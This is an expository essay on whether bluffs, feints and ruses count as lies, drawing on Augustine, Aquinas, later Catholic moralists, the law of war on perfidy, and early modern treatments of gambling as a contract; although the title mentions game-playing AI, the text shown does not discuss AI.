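# Bluffing and Feints in Catholic Moral Theology and in Game-Playing AI

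## What counts as a lie, and why games raise a problem

Catholic moral theology is the study of how people should act, drawing on Scripture, Church teaching and philosophical argument. Its dominant view for some sixteen centuries has been that nobody may tell a lie for any reason. Augustine, the North African bishop who wrote two short books on lying in the late fourth and early fifth centuries, held this view. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican friar whose *Summa Theologiae* became a standard textbook of Catholic theology, agreed, as have most Catholic moralists since.

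Catholic moral theologians have rarely condemned card players for bluffing. The English Jesuit Thomas Slater wrote encyclopedia articles on both lying and gambling in the early twentieth century. In the first, now online as Catholic Answers' *Lying* (2020), he taught that no good result can justify a lie. In the second, Catholic Answers' *Gambling* (2019), he ruled out fraud at cards but allowed "the usual ruses of the game". A player may not mark the cards, but may carefully hide how many trumps he holds. Hiding trumps is easy to reconcile with a ban on lies, since the player says nothing false. Betting heavily on a worthless hand is harder to reconcile with it, and announcing an ace one does not have is harder still. Yet Ferguson, in *ASK FATHER*, a column in which priests answer readers' questions, found no sin even in a card game that depends on false announcements, because everyone at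 the table knows that deception is part of it.

If every lie is wrong, a bluff can be innocent only if it is not a lie. Whether a bluff is a lie depends on the definition, and Augustine and Aquinas defined lying slightly differently.

### Augustine's definition and Aquinas's

In *Against Lying*, Augustine called a lie "a false signification with will of deceiving" (New Advent translation). To signify is to convey something by a sign, usually a word. The sign is false in this sense if it contradicts what the speaker believes, whatever the facts are. Augustine had explained in an earlier book, *On Lying*, that a man who repeats an error in good faith does not lie, while a man who says what he believes to be false does, even if it turns out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells a modern example from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre.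 A prisoner tells his interrogators that the comrade they are hunting is in the cemetery. He is sure that the man is somewhere else, but the man is in the cemetery, and they catch him. By Augustine's test the prisoner lied, even though his statement was true.

Augustine found it much harder to decide whether a lie needs the will to deceive. In *On Lying* he imagined a man who knows that robbers are watching a road. His friend distrusts him and will believe the opposite of whatever he says, so the man keeps him safe by telling him that there are no robbers. A second man, equally distrusted, wants his hearer robbed and truthfully says that the robbers are there. If lying means saying what one believes is false, the first man lied. If it means saying anything in order to deceive, the second did. If either is enough, both lied, and if a lie requires both, neither did. Augustine concluded only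 that a falsehood told in order to deceive is a lie, which nobody disputes, and left open whether anything else counts. Late in life he found the book so obscure that he ordered it destroyed, but nobody carried out the order.

Aquinas did choose. In *Lying*, question 110 of the *Summa*'s long treatment of the virtues, he separated three things that usually occur together:

- The statement is false (he called this material falsity).
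- The speaker wills to state something false (formal falsity).
- The speaker intends to deceive someone (falsity in the effect).

For Aquinas, the second makes a statement a lie. He connected the Latin word for a lie, *mendacium*, with speech *contra mentem*, "against the mind". He held that the intention to deceive completes a lie but is not part of what a lie is. He compared it to the fall of a heavy object, since a stone held in the air is still heavy although it does not drop. On this account, the first man on Augustine's road lied, although he was being kind. Slater preferred Aquinas's version for a similar reason. He pointed out in Catholic Answers that a notorious liar still lies even when he knows that nobody believes him and so has no hope of deceiving anyone.

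The choice of definition matters a great deal for jokes, but less for bluffs. A joker does not want people to believe him, so he is not lying under Augustine's definition, though he may be under Aquinas's. A bluffer does intend to deceive, because he wants his opponent to believe something false about the current hand and pot, even if both of them know that people bluff. A defender of bluffing therefore does better to ask whether the bluffer has signified or asserted anything, a question that arises under both definitions.

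The Church's present summary follows Augustine's wording. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, published by the US bishops' conference (USCCB), defines a lie as "speaking a falsehood with the intention of deceiving". It adds that a person can lie by deeds as well as by words, and that the liar aims to lead someone into error. An earlier text on the Holy See's website limited this to leading into error "someone who has the right to know the truth". According to Catholic Moral Theology's *Liars and Deceivers*, the second English edition dropped that phrase. Had it stayed, card players could easily have argued that bluffing is not lying, since no opponent has a right to know what they hold. Slater had already rejected the same amendment when a French writer proposed it, arguing that it made lying wrong only because of its social effects.

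### Why a harmless lie is still wrong

Aquinas thought lying was wrong in itself. He argued in *Lying* that words are by nature signs of what a person thinks. Using them to signify something one does not think turns them against their purpose, and no good result can justify an act that is bad in kind. He considered the objection that one may lie to prevent a murder, since a false belief is a smaller evil than a killing, just as a surgeon may amputate a limb to save the body. He replied that a lie is disordered apart from the damage it does, and that we may not do something disordered to save others from harm, just as we may not ordinarily steal to give alms. He allowed, however, that we may prudently hide the truth.

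In Catholic Answers, Slater added the argument that if everyone felt free to tell even helpful or amusing lies, people would stop trusting one another. This has little force against a bluff at cards, because nobody's trust in ordinary speech depends on how people bet. Aquinas's argument poses a greater problem for bluffing, because it requires only that the player use a sign contrary to what he thinks, even if there is no victim and no loss of trust.

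If the argument has a weak point, it is the premise that speech has a single governing purpose. Austriaco (2025), a Dominican and a Thomist, disputes that premise in *Not Every Deliberately Willed Spoken Falsehood Is a Lie*. He recalls that when he arrived in the United States, a student asked him "How are you doing?" and was visibly uncomfortable when he answered that he was unwell. The question was meant as a greeting. On his view, someone who replies "Pretty good" while feeling ill has returned the greeting and asserted nothing, so the reply cannot be a lie. Other Thomists answer that speech may serve other purposes too, but only if the speaker still says what he believes. How one judges false words in a game depends heavily on which side one takes.

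None of these writers thought all lies equally bad. In *Lying*, Aquinas sorted lies by the liar's aim. A mischievous lie aims to harm. An officious lie ("officious" here means helpful) aims to help someone or prevent an evil, as when the Hebrew midwives in Exodus lied to Pharaoh to save newborn boys. Aquinas held that God rewarded the midwives for their reverence and kindness, not for the lie. A jocose lie aims to amuse or please. The better the good intended, the lighter the fault, so a lie to save a life is less serious than one to save money. Both are less serious than a jocose lie, because a useful good outranks a pleasant one.

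The more important division is between mortal and venial sin. A mortal sin is incompatible with charity, the love of God and neighbor that, in Aquinas's account, joins the soul to God. A venial sin is still a fault, but it leaves that bond in place. A lie told to injure someone's person, property or good name is mortal. So is a lie about God, or one that misleads a person about something he needs to know. Officious and jocose lies are ordinarily venial, though scandal or unforeseen damage can make them worse. If a high-stakes bluff were a lie at all, it would be hard to class as jocose, since the bluffer aims to win the other player's money.

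Theologians have disagreed about when a joke counts as a jocose lie. Augustine set jokes aside at the start of *On Lying* because the joker's tone shows he means no deceit, and Slater agreed that a remark made "merely and obviously in joke" is no lie. But Aquinas wrote that a humorous lie is deceptive by the kind of act it is, even when the speaker does not mean to deceive and the hearer is not fooled. He followed Augustine in excusing metaphor and fable, because their real statement is the meaning the audience should take from them.

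### Deceiving, concealing and reserving

A person can deceive without lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before and intends her answer to make John believe she hasn't seen him.

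Concealment means only withholding what one knows or intends, without asserting anything false, as Slater's card player does with his trumps. Augustine wrote in *Against Lying* (New Advent text) that not everyone who hides the truth lies, though every liar wants to hide it. His example was Abraham, who told a foreign king that Sarah was his sister. She was his half-sister as well as his wife, so he withheld a truth without saying anything false. But Abraham presumably expected the king to conclude that Sarah was unmarried, which makes his case close to Mary's, and a strict reader could object that hinting at a falsehood still conveys it.

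Mental reservation grew out of the hardest cases, such as when murderers ask whether their victim is in your house and silence may give him away. In 1235 the canon lawyer Raymond of Peñafort suggested, with some hesitation, answering *non est hic*, which in Latin can mean "he is not here" or "he does not eat here". Later writers distinguished two forms, which Slater set out in Catholic Answers' *Mental Reservation* (2020). In a wide reservation, the words or the circumstances carry the second meaning, so an alert listener could find it. For example, a servant may tell a caller that the master is "not at home", which people commonly understand to mean that he is not receiving visitors. In a strict reservation, the speaker silently adds words that make the statement true, as when a servant who has broken a window says "I did not break it" and adds "last year" in his head. Pope Innocent XI condemned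 the strict kind on March 2, 1679, and Catholic theologians stopped defending it. The wide kind remained lawful when there was a good reason for it.

The German Jesuit Paul Laymann had already rejected the servant's answer in the first half of the seventeenth century. As Slater reports in Catholic Answers, Laymann argued that no custom or outward circumstance allowed anyone to take the words in any but their obvious sense, and in that sense they contradicted what the servant knew. By this reasoning, a card player cannot excuse a false statement by giving it a private meaning, but a custom that all the players know might change what the statement means.

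Lies do not require words, either. Aquinas said in *Lying* that a man who means to signify something false by a nod is not free of lying. The next question of the *Summa*, *Of Dissimulation And Hypocrisy* (CCEL text), counts deeds among the outward signs by which people show what they are, and describes dissimulation as a lie told through them. Aquinas again made an allowance for silence, writing that a man who merely omits to show what he is does not dissemble. Many modern philosophers define lying more narrowly. On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as traditional, a lie must be a statement, and a statement needs signs whose meaning is fixed by convention. A nod or a semaphore signal can then be a lie, but a fake limp cannot if it makes no statement. Poker players deceive one another mostly by pushing chips across a table.

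### Poker and Diplomacy

Each poker player holds cards that the others cannot see. In Texas hold'em, the form that the best-known poker programs play, each player receives two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in stages. Between stages the players bet. A player may put money into the pot, match another's bet (a call), increase it (a raise), or give up the hand and any money already bet (a fold). If two or more players remain after the last round of betting, they show their cards and the best five-card hand wins. If all but one fold, the last player takes the pot and need not show anything. A bluffer relies on this second way of winning. In Antithesis Magazine's description, a player with an inferior hand wins by causing an opponent to drop a superior one. Suppose the pot holds $100 and Anna, whose cards are worthless, bets another $100. Ben, who has a pair of tens,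 must pay $100 to find out what she has. Anna will probably lose her bet if he calls, but if he folds, she wins with the worse hand and he may never know it. She need not say anything about her cards, though players may talk, and some talk a good deal.

Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer devised in 1954, has no dice, and the main thing players hide is what they plan to do. Renegade Game Studios, which publishes an edition, recommends seven players, each commanding the armies and fleets of a European great power in the years before the First World War. Each turn, players negotiate, often in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Because every unit is equally strong, an attack on a defended province fails unless other units support it, and those units may belong to another player. After the fall turn, according to Renegade's quick-start rules, players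 build or disband units to match the number of supply centers they control on the map. Play continues until one player wins outright, the survivors agree to a draw, or they reach a time limit set in advance. Suppose the French player asks the English player for help in taking Belgium. The English player agrees, then secretly orders a fleet into the Channel against France, which the French player discovers only when the orders are read out. No rule holds players to their word, and Renegade's rulebook for a variant of the game lists when to break promises among the things a player must know. Here the deceit is in plain words. By Aquinas's definition, the English player lied if the attack was already the plan when the promise was made. A player who meant the promise and changed course an hour later did not lie by that definition, because he said what he intended at the time.

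## Ruses in war: hiding a plan, telling a falsehood, breaking faith

Aquinas openly allowed people to mislead one another in war, in a short article on ambushes. It is the third article in New Advent's *Question 40. War*, an older English translation of the *Summa*'s treatment of war. His argument depends on the difference between hiding a plan and saying something false about it, and it applies as easily to a card game as to an army.

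### Aquinas's argument for ambushes

Aquinas opens with three objections to his own view that ambushes can be just. The first is that an ambush is unjust even in a just cause, because it is a kind of deception and Deuteronomy commands the Israelites to pursue justice by just means. The second is that an ambush seems to offend against faith, as a lie does, and Augustine taught that we must keep faith with everyone, including enemies. The third is based on the Golden Rule, which applies because an enemy is still a neighbor. Since nobody wants to be ambushed, nobody should ambush someone else.

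Aquinas counters these with Augustine's remark that in a just war, it makes no difference to justice whether an army fights openly or from ambush. Augustine based this on God's order to Joshua to lay an ambush behind the Canaanite city of Ai (Hai in older Catholic Bibles). In the passage reproduced in Catena Bible's *Joshua 8:8*, Augustine adds that a just man should think chiefly about whether he has the right to wage the war. For Aquinas, that right requires a sovereign's authority, a just cause and a right intention.

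His own answer runs as follows:

1. The purpose of an ambush is to deceive the enemy.
2. Our words or deeds can deceive a person in two ways.
3. We may tell him something false or break a promise to him. This is always wrong, even in war, because (as Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan, had written) there are rights of war and covenants that even enemies must observe.
4. Or we may simply not declare our purpose or meaning to him. We do not always have to declare it. Christians keep some sacred teaching from unbelievers who would mock it, and a general has much more reason to keep his plan of campaign from the enemy.
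5. An ambush is concealment of this kind, so an army may use one in a just war.

Aquinas ends by denying that ambushes can "be properly called deceptions", which seems to contradict his first step. This is partly a problem with the English translation. Alfred Freddoso's modern translation, *Question 40 War*, has "fraudulent" instead. In the Latin, Aquinas uses *fallere* (to mislead) for what an ambush does to the enemy, but denies that ambushes are properly called *fraudes* (frauds). He therefore accepts that an ambush misleads people but denies that it wrongs them.

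Aquinas says that this is enough to answer the objections and leaves the reader to work out how. An ambush is not unjust, because it is not a fraud. It does not violate good faith, because the attacker has neither told the enemy anything false nor broken a promise to him. The reply to the Golden Rule objection rests on Aquinas's remark that a man's will would be disordered if he wanted nobody ever to hide anything from him. On this reading, the rule tells us to treat others as we could reasonably want them to treat us, and no general can reasonably want the enemy to reveal its plans. Similarly, a card player may hate losing to an ace he did not know about, but he can hardly want everyone to play with their cards face up.

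This works well for soldiers who hide quietly behind a hill. But many ruses also show the enemy something that leads him to the wrong conclusion. Joshua's attack on Ai, the example Augustine and Aquinas rely on, included such a ruse.

### The pretended flight at Ai

The Israelites had already attacked Ai once and fled. In *Joshua Chapter 8*, which sets the Latin Bible beside an English translation, Joshua uses that defeat to set a trap. He sends a force by night to hide behind the city and leads the rest of his army to the other side. He tells his men that when the defenders come out, "we will flee, and turn our backs, as we did before", so that the defenders will think the Israelites are routed again and chase them. All the defenders join the chase, leaving the city unguarded. The hidden force captures it and sets it on fire, the fleeing men turn round, and the two forces kill everyone between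 them.

The hidden force only conceals itself, but the flight is a feint and looks much more like a false statement. The Latin text describes Joshua's men as *simulantes metum*, pretending fear. Aquinas uses the related noun *simulatio* for dissimulation, the lie told by deeds.

God seems to approve of the pretended flight, since he gives Joshua the signal to attack while it is under way. A defender of Aquinas might point out that God commands only the ambush. The flight first appears in Joshua's instructions to his men, so the divine authority that Augustine cites does not strictly cover it. This excuse is too convenient, since anyone who copied Joshua would copy both the ambush and the flight.

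Aquinas does not discuss Ai in New Advent's *Question 111. Dissimulation and hypocrisy*, but he does discuss four other pretenses from Scripture:

- On the road to Emmaus, the risen Christ acted as though he would walk on past the village. Aquinas calls this a figure, an action that stood for a truth, such as his coming ascent to heaven.
- Abraham, on his way to sacrifice Isaac, told his servants that both of them would come back. Aquinas answers that Abraham spoke figuratively and foretold what he did not yet know.
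- David changed his expression before the king of Gath. Aquinas treats this too as a figurative pretense.
- Jehu, a king of Israel, pretended to worship Baal in order to kill Baal's priests. Aquinas sees no need to excuse him, because Jehu was a wicked man. God rewarded his zeal, not his pretense.

Aquinas does not give the easy reply in any of these cases that the person only did something and said nothing. If he had treated Ai the same way, he would have had to call the flight either a figure or a sin. Calling it a figure might clear Joshua, but it would not clear an ordinary general, whose retreats have no prophetic meaning.

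Augustine approved the ambush at Ai but asked whether every wish to deceive counts as a lie, and whether such a lie could be just if the person deceived deserved it. If not, he thought, the events at Ai must be true in some figurative sense. Exell writes in *The Pulpit Commentary on Joshua 8:5* that both Cajetan, the sixteenth-century Dominican who wrote a standard commentary on Aquinas, and later Jesuit commentators thought the feigned flight lawful. Their reason, which Exell quotes in the Latin of the Jesuit Cornelius a Lapide, was that people do not lie as easily by deeds as by words.

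"Not so easily" still allows some deeds to be lies, so the commentators needed a way to tell which. One test is whether the deed has a meaning set by convention. Running away, unlike a nod, has no such meaning, and onlookers infer fear from it as they infer fire from smoke.

Philosopher Paul Grice's essay "Meaning" (1957) makes a related point. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder may lead a detective to suspect that man, but he has not told the detective anything. To tell people something, one must want them to see that one is trying to tell them. Joshua wanted to hide from the men of Ai that he was trying to convince them of his fear, because they would have stayed behind their walls if they had realized it.

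On this account, an action is an assertion when the person means others to take it as a message, usually by relying on a shared convention. Most of Aquinas's examples of sinful pretense fit this definition, since a monk's habit and an act of worship both have public meanings. But Aquinas also writes that "the outward deed is a natural sign of the intention", and counts a man who does good works for applause as falsely signifying a good intention. If giving a false natural sign can be a lie, then Joshua's soldiers lied when they pretended to flee. The account is the better defense of the feint, but it is narrower than what Aquinas wrote.

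### From silence to false radio messages

In the simplest case, a commander says nothing about the troops behind the hill. He does not dissemble, because he has not signified anything, even if he means his silence to mislead.

Camouflage takes some work, but it is still concealment, since a net over a gun stops the enemy from seeing it much as the hill does. A dummy gun gives the enemy something false to see, as the feigned retreat does. Anyone who thinks that Joshua's men lied should therefore think the same of a wooden cannon, while someone who thinks they merely planted misleading evidence can accept both.

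Some ruses, such as false radio messages, use words. In 1944 the Allies sent such messages as part of Operation Fortitude, a plan to mislead Germany about the coming invasion of France. Its southern half was meant to convince German commanders that the main landing would be near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, rather than in Normandy. The Allies invented an army group in southeast England and named General George Patton as its commander. They moored dummy landing craft in English harbors, and radio operators imitated the traffic of units that did not exist. Double agents also gave the Germans false reports. Three days after the Normandy landings, the most trusted of these agents, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol García whom the British called Garbo, told his German handlers that the landings were a diversion. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

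Fortitude therefore contained every kind of ruse. Keeping Normandy secret was concealment, and the landing craft were planted evidence. The radio traffic is harder to classify. Its defenders can say that the operators were addressing colleagues who knew the script, as actors address one another on a stage, and that the Germans were only eavesdropping.

This defense works fairly well for the volume of traffic, from which a listener could infer the size of an army without understanding a word, but less well for the content of the messages. An operator who reports that a nonexistent division has reached Dover has chosen a false sentence because a German listener will understand and believe it. Aquinas's definition of a lie does not require the speaker to address the person he hopes to fool.

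Garbo has no such defense, because he wrote to his handlers, in plain language, what he knew to be untrue. Aquinas's rule condemns this unless, as some have argued, spies are players in a bluffing game and their false reports assert nothing. The gravity of the lie is less clear. He lied to save Allied soldiers, which would ordinarily make the lie officious and venial, but it also helped those soldiers kill Germans.

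On Aquinas's view, Garbo sinned and Joshua did not, though both misled an enemy to win a battle. Many readers will find this hard to accept, but Aquinas would not judge either man by the result. He held that a good result does not excuse even a lie told to prevent a murder, and an exception for generals would need a reason that did not also cover that case.

### Why a false flag of truce is worse

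Suppose that soldiers raise a white flag, wait for the enemy to come forward to talk, and shoot him. Under Aquinas's article, they do wrong for two reasons. The flag is agreed to mean that those who raise it want to parley, so raising it without that wish is a false statement. It also carries a promise not to attack during the parley, which the soldiers break.

These two wrongs can occur separately, because truthfulness concerns whether a person's words match his mind when he speaks, while fidelity concerns whether he later does what he promised. Garbo's report about Normandy was false, but it did not violate a truce. An officer who sincerely raises a flag of truce, then sees how exposed the enemy's envoys are and orders his men to fire, has broken faith but did not lie, because he meant what the flag signified when he raised it.

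Joshua's war also supplies an example of fidelity. In the chapter after the fall of Ai, envoys from the nearby town of Gibeon arrive in worn-out shoes and clothes, claiming to come from a distant country, and Joshua swears to spare them. When he learns that they are neighbors, he keeps the oath, though he makes them woodcutters and water carriers. Ambrose praised him for not breaking his own word to punish other people's deceit. The Gibeonites' use of the shoes is a good example of a deed that supports a lie, because the envoys pointed to them as proof of what they were saying, though wearing old shoes is not an assertion by itself.

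### Vitoria, Suárez and Grotius

Later writers on war mostly agreed about promises but disagreed about falsehoods. Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish Dominican, lectured on the law of war in 1539. He concentrated on who may declare war, for what causes, and whom soldiers may kill or plunder, and left Aquinas's rule about ambushes unchanged. The Jesuit Francisco Suárez discussed ambushes directly in a treatise published in 1621, after his death. He kept the rule, holding that a commander may prudently hide his plans but may not lie, and must honor his promises to the enemy unless the enemy has broken faith first.

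Hugo Grotius, a Dutch Protestant lawyer, loosened the rule four years later in *On the Law of War and Peace*. He began with deeds, separating actions that merely lead people to draw conclusions, such as Joshua's feigned flight, from signs that have an agreed meaning. Grotius thought that a man may walk or run as he pleases and does not vouch for what his enemy infers.

He then went further than Cajetan or Suárez. He held that a false statement is strictly a lie only if it violates the hearer's right to judge freely on the basis of what others tell him. An enemy in war has no such right against us, so a falsehood told to him is not strictly a lie. This view closely resembles the amendment that Slater rejected and the phrase about a "right to know the truth" that the Catechism's editors later removed.

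Grotius did not extend the permission to promises. A promise gives the enemy a new right that the war does not cancel. Grotius could therefore acquit Garbo and still condemn the soldiers with the white flag.

### Ruses and perfidy in modern law

The modern law of war permits and forbids roughly the same deceptions as Grotius did. *Deception (Rules 57–65)* (2012), a chapter of the Red Cross's study of customary law, traces the permission for ruses to the Lieber Code, which governed Union troops in the American Civil War, and to the later Hague Regulations. The fullest statement is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions.

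Article 37 forbids combatants to kill, injure or capture an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. The article's examples are pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a flag of truce, pretending to be wounded, sick or a civilian, and using the emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or neutral states. A ruse also misleads the enemy, or tempts him to act recklessly, but it does not exploit his trust in legal protection. *Ruses of war*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives as examples camouflage, smoke, decoys, feints, mock operations and spreading false information.

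The law differs from Aquinas on the last of these. It treats false information as a lawful ruse, so every element of Fortitude would be lawful, including Garbo's letters. The law protects soldiers' ability to rely on a white flag or a red cross, and a false report about Calais does not weaken that reliance.

The same concern explains why the law treats two similar pretenses differently. In the 1880s the Mahdi's riflemen in Sudan feigned a retreat, drew in an Egyptian army of some 8,000 men under a retired British officer, and destroyed most of it. Under Article 37 that would be a ruse. If one of those riflemen had pretended to be wounded and shot the man who came to help him, it would be perfidy. Both pretenses use deeds rather than words. But soldiers have no duty to spare an enemy who is merely running away, whereas they must spare a wounded man who has stopped fighting. They are less likely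 to show the wounded that mercy once some of them have shot their rescuers.

The law is also less strict than Aquinas about some breaches of trust. Article 37 bans perfidy only when it is used to kill, injure or capture. The United States, which never joined the treaty, reads the customary rule even more narrowly. According to Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*, the Defense Department does not accept that customary law forbids capture by perfidy, although a State Department lawyer had earlier supported a ban that included it. A soldier may also feign death to escape, but not to attack. Aquinas would first ask whether the soldier had signified anything false by keeping still, and only then consider what he did next.

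The rules on enemy uniforms show that the boundary is still unsettled. A uniform has an agreed meaning, so wearing the enemy's looks like a false statement in Aquinas's sense. The treaty forbids it during attacks or to shield or assist military operations. Air University explains that the American rule forbids it in combat but generally allows it otherwise. Grotius had allowed even the use of enemy flags, reasoning that no universal agreement fixed who might use them.

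American guidance describes ruses as measures "against which the enemy ought to take measures to protect itself". This makes the enemy responsible for suspecting a trick, much as card players warn a beginner not to believe every large bet. That responsibility has limits, because a soldier can guard against false surrenders only by refusing to accept real ones.

The same test now applies to computer networks. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, cites the Red Cross's view that a deception is perfidy only if the enemy's confidence rests on a situation that requires legal protection. A forged order from the enemy's own headquarters would ordinarily be a ruse, but a forged invitation to meet a Red Cross delegate would be perfidy if it were sent to lure an officer to his death. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues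 that the current law fails in its purpose, which is to preserve trust in its protections by stopping combatants from abusing them.

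## Tricks in games for stakes: the game as a contract

Aquinas discussed ambushes under the heading of war and games under modesty, the virtue that keeps a person's outward behavior in order. In a question that Freddoso translates as *Modesty as it Exists in Exterior Bodily Movements*, he asked whether serious people may play at all. He thought that they should, and that refusing to play could be a fault.

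### Play as rest for the mind

Aquinas begins by arguing that the soul, like the body, has limited strength and needs rest. The soul tires sooner because thinking also uses the body. It rests through pleasure, so a person who has been reasoning hard needs to stop and enjoy something. Aquinas repeats an old story about St. John the Evangelist, whose games with his disciples had scandalized some onlookers. John asked a disciple who was carrying a bow to draw it again and again, and then asked whether he could go on forever. The disciple said that the bow would break. John replied that the mind would break too if it never relaxed.

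Aquinas adopted Aristotle's term *eutrapelia* for the virtue of playing well. A person with this virtue is good at turning words and actions into relaxation and knows when to stop. Aquinas warned against shameful or harmful amusements, losing one's seriousness altogether, and play that does not suit the person, time or place. He also criticized people who never say anything funny and spoil other people's fun, but he thought playing too much was worse, since we rest in order to act.

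In the same question, Aquinas considered the objection that play excuses acts that would otherwise be sins. He agreed about acts that are wrong only because the person means to injure someone, since a player who means only to amuse has no such intention. But play does not excuse acts that are wrong in kind, such as homicide. Aquinas held that lying is wrong in kind, so he could not have accepted play as an excuse for a lie at the card table.

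He also disapproved of people who study their bearing in order to pretend, so that their movements do not match their inner state. Read strictly, this would condemn a poker player who sighs unhappily over a full house, but not one who keeps his face blank.

Aquinas defined play as words or deeds in which people seek only the soul's pleasure. That definition fits charades better than a card game played for money, where moralists needed to determine who was entitled to the winnings.

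### From recreation to contract

Aquinas touched on this in an article about charity, *Whether one may give alms out of ill-gotten goods?*. He named two kinds of gambling profit that a winner must return and so may not give to the poor. One is money won from people who have no power to give their property away, such as minors and the insane. The other is money a man wins when, out of greed, he lures someone into a game and cheats him. Aquinas added that civil law might forbid gambling profits altogether, though such a law binds only those subject to it and can lapse through disuse.

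Early modern theologians developed these few lines into a large body of doctrine, which *Alea iacta non est* (Sosa Mayor, 2023) traces through their treatises. Until about 1580, writers such as the canon lawyer Martín de Azpilcueta still discussed gambling in books organized around the capital sins. Later authors increasingly moved it into treatises on contracts and restitution, alongside currency exchange, leases, partnerships and mortgages.

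The idea that a wager is a contract was older than that. Birr's *Alea* cites the Dominican Domingo de Soto, who taught in 1553 that natural law permits contracts in which both sides take a risk. The Franciscan Francisco de Alcocer published a treatise on games in 1559 and called any game with an agreed bet a contract, according to *Instruyendo sobre la recreación* (López de Prado Ortiz-Arce, 2019). Alcocer described moves in chess, cards and ball games in enough detail to suggest that he played them. He held that no game was bad in itself, and he approved of moderate stakes because playing "dry", for nothing, was "a very cold thing". Nearly 80 percent of his book concerns winnings, frauds, bets and the law, and only about 18 percent deals solely with sin and the commandments.

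After 1580, theologians, especially Jesuits, came to base a contract's force on the free will of the people who made it. The Flemish Jesuit Leonard Lessius taught that even a bare agreement, without legal formalities, binds in conscience. But these writers held that this freedom was limited by commutative justice, which governs exchanges between individuals. Nobody may enrich himself at another's expense, so what each party gives should balance what he receives.

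Although one player goes home with all the money, the theologians found balance in what the players exchange before anyone knows the result. The Milanese theologian Martino Bonacina defined gaming as a contract in which each player risks losing something of his own in the hope of winning what the other has staked. The Dominican Francisco Guijarro later wrote, more briefly, that in a game one buys the hope of winning with the danger of losing.

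The transfer of money raised no great difficulty either. If I may give my friend ten dollars, I may also promise it to him if he beats me at cards. Father Masterson (1901), in *Gambling*, an article for a Melbourne Catholic magazine, used this argument against reformers who thought all gambling wicked. Alcocer had already answered the complaint that luck taints the profit. A man who insures a ship also depends on luck, and nobody thinks he should refuse the insurance money if the ship sinks.

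Greed was a more serious worry. As late as the end of the eighteenth century, the Dominican Pedro Miravete held that anyone who plays mainly for gain commits a sin, even if the gain is small. By then most moralists had long taken a milder view. The Jesuit Juan de Salas, who wrote a treatise on gaming in 1617, listed several leading theologians who thought it at most a venial sin. Salas argued that greed offends against generosity, but that a player who wants another man's money through a fair contract does him no injustice. A greedy winner might therefore have sinned without being obliged to return the money.

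The contract also bound the loser to pay. Slater (1907), in *Betting*, taught that a bet is valid if it is made on fair conditions and for an honest purpose, so gamblers must in conscience pay their "debts of honor".

### Whose money, and whose choice

By Slater's time, theologians commonly required four things of a game for stakes. His encyclopedia article on gambling, in Catholic Answers, gives them as follows:

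1. The stake belongs to the player, who may dispose of it freely.
2. The player acts freely, without unjust compulsion.
3. Nobody commits fraud, though players may use the usual ruses.
4. There is some sort of equality between the players.

A gambler must be free to dispose of what he stakes. He may not bet stolen money, nor may a lawyer bet his client's funds or a parent the money the family lives on. Masterson added that a man may not bet even money he owns outright if he needs it to pay his debts.

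In early modern Europe this condition chiefly affected sons up to the age of twenty-five, married women and clergy, who often could not transfer property on their own authority. Anyone who won money from a player without that authority never became its owner and had to return it, even if the loser had been eager to play. A son could, however, stake what he had earned in war or in the king's service. According to Birr, some theologians also let university students gamble with four or five percent of their monthly allowance, even against a father's express orders, because gambling was a point of honor among young men of good family.

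It could be hard to judge whether a player had consented freely. Everyone agreed that forcing a man to play at knifepoint was a sin, but players also said things like "I won't pay you unless you keep playing", or called a man a coward for leaving. Sosa Mayor describes confessors trying to work out whether such pressure had taken away a particular player's freedom, considering whether his honor was at stake and whether he frightened easily. The Jesuit Pedro de Calatayud thought that even slight fear made the contract void in conscience, although a civil court would require grave fear.

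Theologians also disagreed about what a winner owes if he forced his opponent to play. Masterson reports that Juan de Lugo, a seventeenth-century Spanish Jesuit and cardinal, required the winner to make good the whole loss. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century moralist and saint, disagreed because he thought bad luck or the winner's skill had caused the loss, not the threat. But he also held that a player who had joined out of fear could cancel the contract afterward, and that the winner must then repay him. In practice, the two views differ mainly when the loser never asks for his money back.

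### Fraud and the laws of the game

The theologians wrote at length about marked cards, mirrors and accomplices. They held that a cheat sins and must return what he won. Salas classed cheating with theft, as Cajetan had done a century earlier. The comparison is a good one because a thief takes property against the owner's will, and a player who stakes 100 on a fair deal has not agreed to hand it over after a crooked one.

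The Jesuit Fernando Rebello explained in 1608 why other tricks are different. According to Sosa Mayor, Rebello counted all fraud in the proper sense as sin, whether it broke the general laws of justice or the rules of the particular game. If a trick was not strictly fraud, and the laws of the game (*leges ludi*) permitted it, the player was free "from all sin and restitution". Feigning fear was one such trick. A card player feigns fear when he hesitates and looks worried before betting on an excellent hand, hoping that his opponent will bet more.

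Bonacina defined the laws of the game as those that people observe in the place where they are playing, which makes them partly a matter of local custom. A sigh that is routine in one card room might be bad form in another. A visitor may therefore not know which tricks to expect, yet the theologians defended tricks on the grounds that everyone at the table knows the common ones and most people use them, so they do not upset the equality between the players. Jesuits, Dominicans and Franciscans all accepted this defense.

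The argument drew on a maxim from Roman law, *volenti et consentienti nulla sit iniuria*, which means that no wrong is done to someone who is willing and consents. Suppose Ben knows that poker players feign weakness and plays anyway. If Anna feigns weakness and wins his money, he has lost it in a way he agreed to risk. He did not know which hand she would do it on, but the game would be pointless if players knew that in advance.

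Marking cards is wrong for the same reason. Everyone expects Slater's card player to hide his trumps. A player who marks the cards can also read the other players' hands, while they bet as if he could not. They have consented to being misled about his cards, but not to his seeing theirs. Even if cheating were common in the town, marking the cards would be wrong unless the players had agreed to allow it.

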